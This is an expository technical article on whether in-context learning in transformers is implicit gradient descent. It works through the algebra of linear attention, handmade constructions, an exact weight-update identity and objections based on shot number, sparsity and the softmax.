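# In-context learning as implicit gradient descent, and the effect of shot number and pre-training

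## In-context learning, gradient descent and the claim that connects them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training on a large body of text has set. After this pre-training, a user can still get the model to do a particular task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In-context learning (ICL) means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged. Each input-label pair is a demonstration, and the shot number is how many demonstrations there are. A three-shot prompt for judging film reviews might look like this:

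```
Review: A warm, funny film with a fine cast.   Sentiment: Positive
Review: The plot goes nowhere for two hours.   Sentiment: Negative
Review: I would happily watch it again.        Sentiment: Positive
Review: I left before the end.                 Sentiment:
```

A capable model continues with "Negative". Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, used this template with a GPT model of 1.3 billion parameters. It labelled 65.9% of the validation reviews correctly with no demonstrations and 89.0% with up to 32. (They kept the set of demonstrations that did best on validation, which flatters the second figure.)

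In ordinary machine learning, examples improve a model by changing its weights. Fine-tuning, for instance, updates them by gradient descent on given examples. The prompt above leaves the weights unchanged, and nothing carries over to the next user's prompt. Any effect of the demonstrations must therefore occur within the forward pass, the single run of computation from input to output. One proposed explanation is that the forward pass itself amounts to gradient descent on the demonstrations. The main rival is the Bayesian account, which holds that the demonstrations help the model infer which of its pre-training tasks the prompt presents. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists both among the current theoretical accounts.

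### A gradient step

Gradient descent fits a model to examples by repeated corrections. Take a linear model, which multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to predict a label $y$, and suppose there are $N$ examples. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. With squared error it is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a gradient step moves $W$ the opposite way:

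$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

Each example contributes its current error times its input, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the weight starts at 0. The loss is then 5 and the gradient is −5. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.5 and cuts the loss to about 2.8. A rate of 0.4 reaches the correct weight, 2, in one step. A rate of 1 overshoots to 5 and raises the loss above its starting value. When inputs have several dimensions, a single rate rarely suits every direction. A preconditioner is a matrix that addresses this by rescaling the gradient before the step. A single learning rate is the simplest preconditioner.

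The gradient also depends on which examples are used. In the toy problem, the first example alone gives a gradient of −2, the second alone gives −8, and the two together give −5. Gradient noise is the random difference between the gradient computed on a few examples and the gradient on all of them. It appears here even though both labels are exactly right.

### Attention, with and without the softmax

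Most current language models are transformers, whose layers use an operation called attention to move information between positions in the text. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains how it works. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores each position so far by taking the dot product of its key with the current query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In the review prompt, the query at the final position can match keys at the earlier reviews and labels, and the values there then contribute to the prediction.

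Most of the proofs in this field use linear attention, which is attention with the softmax removed, so that the output is a plain weighted sum of values. Without the softmax, one can regroup the sum:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q)=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q .$$

On the right, one matrix holds everything the layer took from the demonstrations, and it multiplies the query $q$ as a weight matrix would. In the toy problem, the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are their labels 2 and 4, and the query is a new input, 3. The weighted sum is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, which becomes 1.5 when scaled by $\eta/N$ = 0.05. After its gradient step at rate 0.1, the linear model also predicts 0.5×3 = 1.5 for this input. The predictions match in general for one step from a zero weight, if the layer's matrices produce the right keys and values.

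Irie and Gershman explain that the softmax, which linear attention omits, allows sharp discrimination among a large set of stored items, and that the basic linear transformer performs well below the standard one in practice. A theorem about linear attention therefore describes a weaker architecture than the one most language models use.

The regrouping is much older than language models. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the "dual form" of a linear layer to work from 1964. In this form, the output of a layer trained by gradient descent equals its initial output plus attention over all its training examples. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that, apart from normalisation, linear attention matches a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the fast-changing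 weights of another. GPT-3's few-shot results gave these identities a new use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the 175-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% on a trivia benchmark with no demonstrations and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, without any gradient updates.

An implicit weight update is the change to an imagined weight matrix that would have the same effect on the query as the demonstrations have. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) use "implicit" for a computation that the hardware never performs but whose output would be identical to that of the real forward pass. An implicit gradient is an implicit weight update interpreted as a gradient step on an inner loss, which is the error on the demonstrations that the forward pass is supposed to reduce.

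Much of the dispute is about whether the update can be called a gradient step. A sum of values times keys does not by itself define a loss, so the claim requires showing which loss the update lowers and on what data. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes the dual-form reading for leaving both unspecified.

### Four claims under one slogan

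"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean at least four things:

1. The existence claim: some setting of a transformer's weights makes a forward pass over the demonstrations equal to a gradient step on them.
2. The training claim: training a transformer on sequences of regression examples finds such weights.
3. The strong correspondence: ICL in a pretrained language model acts like fine-tuning that same model on the demonstrations.
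4. The rewriting claim: one can rewrite any effect of context as a change of weights.

*Revisiting the Hypothesis* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) divides the claims in this list most usefully, into two hypotheses. Hypothesis 2 is that, for a given task, there exist transformer weights with which ICL is algorithmically equivalent to gradient descent. It covers both the existence claim and the training claim, because the weights can be either handmade or trained. Hypothesis 1 is that the equivalence holds for any weights that result from self-supervised pre-training (learning to predict raw text) and for any well-defined task. It covers the strong correspondence, along with versions in which the descent alters only some part of the model. No amount of evidence for Hypothesis 2 can establish Hypothesis 1, because equivalence for some weights does not imply equivalence for all pre-trained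 weights.

One example and a proof are enough to establish the existence claim. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) provides both for a single layer of linear attention and a squared-error loss, using matrices written by hand. No experiment can overturn this result, but it doesn't show whether training ever produces those matrices, since the same architecture can carry out many other computations.

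The training claim is tested on regression-trained transformers, which are small transformers trained directly on sequences of regression examples, not on natural text. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) draws a random vector $w$ of 20 numbers and a set of random inputs, labels each input $x$ with $w^{\top}x$, and trains the network to predict the label of a final input. Each prompt has its own $w$, so memorising one answer doesn't help and the network has to learn a procedure. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this as learning a learning algorithm.

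However, accurate predictions are not enough to tell which algorithm a model uses. Ordinary least squares is also optimal on this problem, but it solves for the best fit directly, without gradient descent. Stronger tests are to compare the trained weights with the handmade ones, or to try inputs unlike those in training, where different algorithms give different answers. For a single linear layer, von Oswald and colleagues report close agreement in both tests. They also expect their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", which seems right.

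The strong correspondence is a claim about actual language models. Dai and colleagues proposed it when they described ICL as "implicit finetuning", and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) named it. To test it, one compares two outputs from the same pretrained model: one with the demonstrations and the query in the prompt, and one after fine-tuning on those demonstrations, with only the query in the prompt. Under the strict definition Shen and colleagues adopt, the two outputs must agree for every set of demonstrations and every query.

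Similar accuracy is weak evidence that ICL works like gradient descent, because two different procedures can get the same share of answers right. Comparing full output probabilities, internal activations and responses to reordered demonstrations gives stronger evidence, but these comparisons need controls. Deutch and colleagues found that untrained transformers, which cannot do ICL, reached similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones, so such scores are poor evidence of anything learned in pre-training.

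Success with regression-trained transformers does not carry over to the strong correspondence, for two reasons. First, a regression-trained transformer is trained only on input-label pairs from the family of tasks it is tested on, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. Second, as Deutch and colleagues point out, the gradients differ. The regression work uses the gradient of a small function, usually a linear one, with a simple formula, while the work on language models uses the gradient of the entire transformer with respect to its own weights. A language model could run gradient descent on a small linear model inside itself and still behave nothing like a fine-tuned copy of itself, so a failure of the strong correspondence would not rule out every gradient-based account of language models.

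The rewriting claim also rests on a proof, which Dherin and colleagues give for blocks in which attention feeds an ordinary feed-forward network. Their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. That generality limits its use as an explanation, because the identity holds equally for models that can do ICL and models that cannot. They also acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient steps on a loss chosen to fit. Experiments can test whether the update lowers an error that matters for the task.

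### Why shot number and pre-training amount matter

Shen and colleagues concede that their Hypothesis 1 may be too strong. They suggest that a more reasonable version might hold only for certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations, though they could not specify which. If the forward pass does take a gradient step on the demonstrations, the shot number is the sample size used to compute that step. In the toy problem, one example gave a gradient of −2 or −8, depending on which one was used, and both together gave −5. The argument that implicit gradients are noisy at low shot numbers starts from this variation between small samples.

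Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more demonstrations on most of their tasks, and that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened in larger models. This rise is not enough to confirm the gradient-descent interpretation, because a model could produce the same curve just by better identifying which familiar task it has been given. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from training.

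Pre-training amount is how much training the model had before it saw the prompt. Researchers count it in optimisation steps, tokens of text or distinct training tasks. These measures don't always increase together, since a long run may revisit a handful of tasks many times. The amount matters because the model has to acquire any learning procedure in its forward pass through training. Irie and Gershman argue that next-token prediction is a natural source of such a procedure because the model predicts a token and then receives the true one as feedback, which is the format one would use to deliberately train a network to learn from examples.

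In the regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, training also sets the inner learning rate. A model with too little pre-training might therefore take a step of the wrong size, or no gradient step at all. Neither error is gradient noise in the sense defined above, so adding demonstrations, which reduces that noise, does not by itself correct them.

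## Algebraic constructions: how attention can carry out a gradient step

The existence claim rests on a few lines of matrix algebra, which start from ordinary training. Take a linear layer with starting weights $W_0$ and train it by gradient descent on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Each example adds an outer product $e_i x_i^{\top}$ to the weights, which is the matrix that results from multiplying a column vector by a row vector. The vector $e_i$ is the error signal, equal to minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on that example. With squared error it is proportional to the label minus the prediction, so an example that the layer already gets right adds nothing. For a new input $x$, the trained layer outputs

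$$\Big(W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)x \;=\; W_0x+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

The last term is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query, which proves the dual form. The proof covers training runs of any length, because Irie and colleagues store a separate key and value each time an example is used in training. They also point out that if the new input is at right angles to every training input, all the attention scores are zero, so training has no effect on the output, which is $W_0x$.

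Dai and colleagues read the equation from right to left. They take an attention layer of a GPT model and write $x'_i$ for the vectors of the demonstration tokens and $X$ for the vectors of the query's own tokens. They drop the softmax and a scaling factor "for ease of qualitative analysis", after which the layer's output splits in two:

$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}q=(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q .$$

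Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the trained matrices that produce keys and values, and $q$ is the attention query. $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the layer would apply with no demonstrations (zero-shot learning), and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is the implicit weight update. The values $W_Vx'_i$ take the place of the error signals in the dual form, so Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients". In their account, the model computes meta-gradients from the demonstrations during the forward pass, and attention applies them to the zero-shot weights. This is their theoretical basis for calling ICL implicit fine-tuning, a description they then tested on six classification datasets.

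The notation makes the analogy look closer than it is. The layer computes $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ from the query's text, so unlike stored weights, it changes with every query. The "training examples" are individual tokens, so one film review supplies a dozen or so, most of them without a label. Separating $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ cleanly from the demonstrations' contribution also requires dropping the softmax. With the softmax, all positions share one normalising sum, so adding demonstrations shrinks the attention weights on the query's own tokens.

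The larger gap is that this algebra does not require the value $W_Vx'_i$ to be an error. Von Oswald and colleagues close this gap for a special case by choosing the matrices so that each value is an error.

### A layer whose values are errors

In their construction each token holds an input and its label stacked together, $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$. A layer with a single attention head adds to every token the vector

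$$P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_Ve_i)(W_Ke_i)^{\top}W_Qe_j ,$$

where $P$ is a projection matrix that acts last. Proposition 1 in von Oswald and colleagues is that the following choices turn this addition into one gradient step on the squared-error loss:

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices therefore keep the input and erase the label, so the attention scores are plain dot products $x_i^{\top}x_j$. The value matrix turns $(x_i,y_i)$ into $W_0x_i-y_i$, the error of a linear model with weights $W_0$. The projection multiplies the attention output by the learning rate divided by $N$. The layer leaves the inputs unchanged and replaces each label $y_j$ with $y_j-\Delta W x_j$, where $\Delta W$ is exactly the gradient step given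 earlier, taken from $W=W_0$.

The layer updates the labels rather than the weights. The two are equivalent because the error depends only on the difference between prediction and label, so lowering the label by $\Delta Wx_i$ changes the error exactly as raising the prediction by that amount would. For the query, the label slot starts at $-W_0x$ and ends at $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$, so multiplying by −1 gives the updated model's prediction. In the simplest case, $W_0$ is zero, so the slot starts at zero.

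This is also why $K$ layers give $K$ steps. After the first layer, each demonstration carries the label $y_i-\Delta Wx_i$. A second layer with the same matrices computes its values from these new labels:

$$W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta Wx_i)=(W_0+\Delta W)x_i-y_i .$$

These are the errors of the updated model, so the second layer's sum is the gradient at the updated weights. The same argument applies to every later layer.

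Stacking layers works only if each demonstration can attend to all the others. In GPT-style models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first demonstration receives nothing from the second. The query is last in the prompt, so its first step is still correct, but the later steps differ. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* cites follow-up work in which attention layers under this restriction behave more like online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example.

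### Two demonstrations, worked through

Gradient descent starts at $W=0$ with a learning rate of 1. The demonstrations are $x=(1,0)$ with label 2 and $x=(0,1)$ with label −1, and the query is $(1,1)$. The weights that fit both demonstrations are $(2,-1)$, so the true answer for the query is 1.

With $W=0$ both predictions are 0, and the gradient step is half the sum of each label times its input:

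$$W=\tfrac12\big[\,2\cdot(1,0)+(-1)\cdot(0,1)\,\big]=(1,-0.5).$$

The prediction for the query is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Linear attention computes the same value without forming $W$. The query's dot product with each demonstration input is 1, so the output is ½(2×1 + (−1)×1) = 0.5.

For the second step, the updated model predicts 1 and −0.5 on the two demonstrations, so it has covered half the distance to each label. The step adds (0.5, −0.25), which brings the weights to (1.5, −0.75) and the prediction to 0.75. Inside the constructed transformer, the same computation appears as changes to the label slots:

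| | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Each further layer would halve the remaining error. With a learning rate of 2, a single layer would reach the true answer, but only because these two inputs are perpendicular and equally long.

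### Towards a real transformer

The construction seems unlike a language model in two ways. Its inner model is linear, and each token already contains both an input and its label. Von Oswald and colleagues address each difference with a further proposition. First, if a feed-forward network transforms the inputs into features $m(x)$, the attention layer after it takes a gradient step on a linear model of those features, and that model can be a highly nonlinear function of the original input. Second, if inputs and labels arrive as alternating tokens, an extra attention layer can use position information to copy each label into the token before it. This covers prompts in which each input is a single token followed by its label. A film review is much longer, so a language model would also have to condense it into one vector first.

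Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, stay closer to the standard architecture, keeping the softmax, the feed-forward layers and the separate tokens for inputs and labels. They show that one transformer layer can copy entries between positions, multiply, divide or add. A gradient step on one demonstration is then a short sequence of these operations. The network copies the input next to its label, computes the current prediction, subtracts the label, multiplies the error by the input and uses the result to adjust a weight vector held in its activations. It then copies this vector to the query's position and multiplies it by the query input to get the prediction.

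Multiplying two activations is difficult because a feed-forward layer only applies fixed matrices and a fixed nonlinear function, here GeLU. Akyürek and colleagues use the curvature of GeLU near zero, where $\text{GeLU}(a+b)-\text{GeLU}(a)-\text{GeLU}(b)$ is about $0.8\,ab$. Dividing this difference by 0.8 gives about 0.0099 for 0.1 times 0.1, and shrinking the inputs first can make the relative error arbitrarily small.

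The program needs a constant number of layers per demonstration, so the depth required for one pass over $n$ demonstrations is proportional to $n$. A network of fixed depth could therefore run it only up to some maximum shot number, whereas the layer in von Oswald and colleagues handles all the demonstrations at once. Akyürek and colleagues use the same four operations to compute ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) by exact updates that involve no gradient, so the same architecture can run either method.

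### One sum, several losses

The dual form does not specify a loss function. Irie and colleagues derive it from a general proposition about any sum of outer products, and gradient descent is just one way to produce such a sum. So if we start from an attention layer and work backwards, the "error signals" are only the layer's value vectors.

One can always look for a loss that fits, and more than one does. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, work with classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct class. Write each label as a vector $y_i$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A model with zero weights gives each of $C$ classes the probability $1/C$, so the error signal for a demonstration is proportional to $y_i$ minus a vector whose entries are all $1/C$. That vector shifts every class score by the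 same amount, and such a shift has no effect on the final probabilities. What remains is

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x),$$

which is also the result of one squared-error step from zero. The attention sum is thus equally a step on either loss.

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* supplies a third candidate, built to fit whatever values the layer has. Its loss is the negative dot product between each value and the model's prediction for the matching key, summed over the demonstration tokens and scaled. This answers the complaint that Dai and colleagues named no loss or dataset. But the loss is linear in the weights, so it has no minimum and its gradient is the same everywhere. A demonstration therefore contributes just as much to the update when the model already predicts it perfectly as when it doesn't.

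In the two-demonstration example, one step from $W=0$ on a dot-product loss scaled by $1/N$ gives the weights (1, −0.5) and the prediction 0.5, just as squared error does. Further steps on the dot-product loss give predictions of 1, 1.5 and 2, overshooting the correct answer of 1, while squared error gives 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. A single layer that starts from zero is therefore consistent with both interpretations.

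Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one layer with $W_0=0$ is also equivalent to kernel smoothing, a method from the 1960s that predicts by weighting the known labels according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. They argue that the smoothing view is limited to single layers, because deeper networks can keep transforming the labels over several steps. That seems right, and it means that the interesting evidence for gradient descent has to come from what happens after the first step, or from nonzero starting weights.

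### The objections from shot number and sparsity

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, ask whether a real language model's weights could resemble the hand-constructed ones. They first doubt that a trained model could have the construction's projection matrix, which is $\eta/N$ times the identity. This matrix changes with the shot number $N$, but a trained model uses the same projection for prompts of every length. With no demonstrations, $N=0$ and the matrix's diagonal entries would be infinite.

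The $N=0$ case by itself is not very damaging. With no demonstrations there is nothing to sum, and a layer with any finite projection would simply add zero. The dependence on $N$ matters more. Suppose a linear layer has the projection ½, which is right for the two demonstrations above, and the prompt repeats each of them several times. The average gradient is unchanged, but the layer's sum grows with every copy:

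| Demonstrations in the prompt | Effective learning rate | Prediction (true answer 1) | Inner loss (1.25 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

With twelve correct demonstrations the layer does worse than with none, because the step is too long. There is no gradient noise here, since every prompt contains the same two examples in equal proportion. A linear layer can avoid this problem only if another part of the network supplies the number of demonstrations. Softmax removes much of the difficulty because it divides by a sum over the whole prompt and so produces an average. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that softmax attention adapted to different prompt lengths without rescaling, while linear attention needed an explicit factor for the length. The objection is therefore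 serious for linear attention but much less so for the softmax attention that language models use.

Shen and colleagues' second doubt is about how many zeros the construction requires. Its key and query matrices have ones on part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If the input and the label are each that size, each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million entries, of which only 4,096 are not zero. More than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would therefore have to be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so Shen and colleagues counted those below a small threshold, and LLaMA's matrices still fell far short of these proportions.

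But the construction isn't unique, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted. The layer's output depends on the key and query matrices only through their product, and on the value and projection matrices only through theirs. Replace the identity block in both $W_K$ and $W_Q$ with a rotation by 45 degrees. For two-dimensional inputs this is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^{\top}R=I .$$

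The block now has no zeros, but every attention score is unchanged. Counting zeros in the separate matrices is therefore a poor test. Even the products need not be sparse, because a network could store inputs and labels along rotated directions, spreading each over all the coordinates of a token.

This reply rebuts the sparsity argument by showing that dense weights are compatible with a gradient step, but it doesn't show that LLaMA's weights perform one. A better test would look for the structure in the products after allowing for such rotations. For a language model, that requires first finding which directions hold the "input" and which hold the "label", and the construction doesn't show how to do this. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds such weights even in small transformers.

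### Putting the softmax back

The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For small scores, $e^s$ is about $1+s$, so each demonstration gets a weight roughly proportional to 1 plus its dot product with the query. A gradient step uses only the dot product, while the 1 adds the average of all the values to the output, whatever the query is.

In the two-demonstration example, with the labels as values, softmax and linear attention both give 0.5 for the query (1, 1). For (0, 0), linear attention correctly gives 0, but softmax attention gives 0.5. For (2, 2), where the true answer is 2, linear attention gives 1 and softmax attention again gives 0.5. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the labels, so its output always stays between −1 and 2. A larger projection could widen that range, but the output for (0, 0) would still not be 0.

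Von Oswald and colleagues suggest cancelling the offset with a second attention head. If its scores have the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the two 1s cancel and the dot products add. This is only approximate, and after normalisation each demonstration is weighted by its score minus the average score. In the example both scores are 1, so the two heads cancel completely and predict 0. With many demonstrations whose inputs average out to zero, the average score is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. In trained layers, He and colleagues found such positive and negative heads, which together approximate what they call a "debiased" gradient step.

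Another way to handle the softmax is to keep it and change the inner model. The exponential of a dot product is itself a dot product between transformed versions of the two vectors, usually in a space of infinitely many dimensions. One can then treat attention as a gradient step on a linear model in that space. Dragutinović and colleagues do this for input vectors of length one and find that the normalisation acts as a learning rate, which is smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the query. Each query therefore has its own step size and its own updated model, whereas ordinary gradient descent completes the step before any query is given and uses the same updated model for all of them.

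The gap between the two kinds of attention also depends on the shot number. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) study prompts whose tokens are drawn independently from one distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean zero, softmax attention over an infinitely long prompt is exactly linear in the query. This is because weighting a Gaussian by an exponential only shifts its mean, by an amount proportional to the exponent, as *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) explains in a related proof. So, given suitable values, softmax attention converges to the same predictor as linear attention as the prompt grows.

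For a prompt of $L$ tokens, Boursier and Boyer bound the average squared distance from this limit by a constant times $\ln(L)/L^{c}$. The exponent $c$ depends on the layer's weights and on how spread out the tokens are, so no fixed number of demonstrations is always enough. Part of the distance is sampling noise, which linear attention also has. Theorems about linear attention therefore describe softmax layers better with hundreds of demonstrations than with three. When the tokens are not Gaussian, the output still converges as the prompt grows, but the limit may not be linear, and the tokens in text are neither Gaussian nor independent.

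On some tasks, linear attention performs worse than softmax attention even with unlimited training data. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such task, in which the answer depends on a single token at a random position. Softmax attention can reach the lowest error that any method could achieve, because it can put nearly all its weight on one position. A prompt in which one demonstration determines the answer and the rest are irrelevant presents a similar problem, so a gradient step averaged over all the demonstrations is a poor model of what softmax attention can do in that case.

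## An exact identity: any context can be rewritten as a weight change

Dherin and colleagues show that, in each transformer block, a change to the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that follows attention can exactly reproduce the effect of any context. This holds for any weights, even with softmax, whereas the handmade layers of the previous section perform a gradient step only with carefully chosen weights.

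### From a context vector to a weight update

Let $a$ be the attention output at the query's position when the query is alone in the prompt. Let $a_C$ be the output at the same position when a context $C$, such as a set of demonstrations, precedes the query. The difference $\delta=a_C-a$ is the context vector. Since only attention moves information between positions, $\delta$ holds everything the context contributes to the query in this block.

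The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, so it computes $Wa$ without the context and $Wa_C$ with it. To get the second result from the first input, the weights must change by some $\Delta W$ that satisfies the matching equation

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa_C ,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta W\,a=W\delta .$$

The equation fixes what $\Delta W$ does to one vector, $a$, and leaves it free in every other direction, so it has infinitely many solutions. Dherin and colleagues pick the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared entries:

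$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying this by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator. The update has rank one (it is a column times a row) and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $a$. The only condition is that $a$ is not zero.

A two-dimensional case is easy to check. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

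The context vector is (2, 0), and $W\delta$ is also (2, 0). Since $\lVert a\rVert^2=2$, the formula gives

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The updated matrix sends $a$ to (5, 1), which is also where the original matrix sends $a_C$. Both matrices send the perpendicular input (1, −1) to (−1, −1). An update with a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere would also solve the matching equation, but its squared entries sum to 4, compared with 2 for the update used here.

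Most transformers have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the output of the feed-forward network. Changing $W$ cannot affect that path, so Dherin and colleagues also add $\delta$ to the bias of the network's last layer. This part of the update only moves the attention layer's contribution from one term of a sum to another.

Making both changes in every block extends the identity to a whole stack. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a regression-trained transformer with 10 blocks, using prompts of 100 demonstrations with two-dimensional inputs. The updated model without the demonstrations matched the original model with them to about one part in a million. The identity is a theorem, so the difference is rounding error, and the test confirms the calculation but isn't evidence about how ICL works. In a single-block version of the test, the two models' validation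 losses agreed at every checkpoint during training, so the agreement doesn't depend on how well the model has learned the task.

### Adding one token at a time

So far the context arrives all at once. Dherin and colleagues also compute the update for the first context token alone, then for the first two, and so on, always for the same query. Write $a_i$ for the attention output after $i$ context tokens, with $a_0=a$, and $W_i$ for the matching weights. Adding token $i+1$ changes the weights by

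$$W_{i+1}-W_i=\frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1}-a_i)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose that in the example above the attention output moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2) after one token and to (3, 1) after two. The two changes are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and their sum is the $\Delta W$ found before.

Proposition 2.6 in Dherin and colleagues expresses this sequence as online gradient descent, with one token for each step. The learning rate is $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$, and the loss at step $i$ is

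$$L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(G_i^{\top}W),\qquad G_i=W_0\,(a_i-a_{i+1})\,a^{\top}.$$

The trace here is the sum of the products of matching entries in $G_i$ and $W$, so its gradient is simply $G_i$.

This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in their Remark 2.7, any additive sequence is gradient descent on some linear loss. If weights drift at random, for instance, one can divide each change by minus the learning rate and call the result a gradient. How informative the result is therefore depends on what the gradient measures. Here it measures how far the next token moves the attention output, and it is zero when the token makes no difference. That is a sensible measure of a token's influence, but it involves no label or prediction error. It also uses the starting weights $W_0$ throughout, so the step for a given token doesn't shrink when the updated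 model already predicts well.

Dherin and colleagues also describe a different sequence of weight updates for the same forward pass. It removes tokens from the front of the prompt and absorbs each into the weights while the rest stay in place. Each step multiplies the current weights by a new factor instead of adding a term built from $W_0$. Both sequences reproduce the output for this query, but they pass through different weights and generally end at different ones. The weights don't change during the actual forward pass, so the model follows neither sequence.

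Two experiments test whether the additive sequence nevertheless behaves like learning. In the first, Dherin and colleagues trained a one-block transformer on regression and gave it a new task with two unknown coefficients. They compared the test loss after $i$ demonstrations in the prompt with the test loss after $i$ steps of explicit fine-tuning, which changed only the matrix $W$ and used one demonstration per step. The two losses fell similarly. This only weakly supports an equivalence, because the labels have no noise. Two demonstrations are therefore normally enough to determine both coefficients, and any competent method will produce a falling curve. They also tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning, and a comparison of losses can't show whether the two weight changes resemble each other.

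The second experiment measured the size of the successive weight changes as the prompt grew. With attention, the changes shrank towards zero, like the steps of a converging optimiser, but they did not when attention was replaced by a recurrent layer, which carries a single running state from token to token. The identity holds for both layers, so it cannot explain the convergence, which must come from the layer that processes the context.

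Attention can produce this decay regardless of what it has learned, because it computes a weighted average. If the softmax weights are fairly even, the third item moves the average about a third of the way towards itself, and the hundredth moves it about a hundredth of the way. An untrained softmax layer would show much the same pattern. Shrinking updates are therefore compatible with gradient descent on the demonstrations, but we would also expect them from averaging alone.

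### When the update contains a least-squares gradient

For some weights, the gradient does measure prediction error. Dherin and colleagues give linear-attention weights for which their update becomes a gradient on a least-squares loss. This connects the identity to von Oswald and colleagues' construction. We can see the connection in a simple case that uses the two demonstrations from the previous section, (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label −1. Attention uses the inputs as keys and the labels as values, and the next layer reads only the label slot of the query's token.

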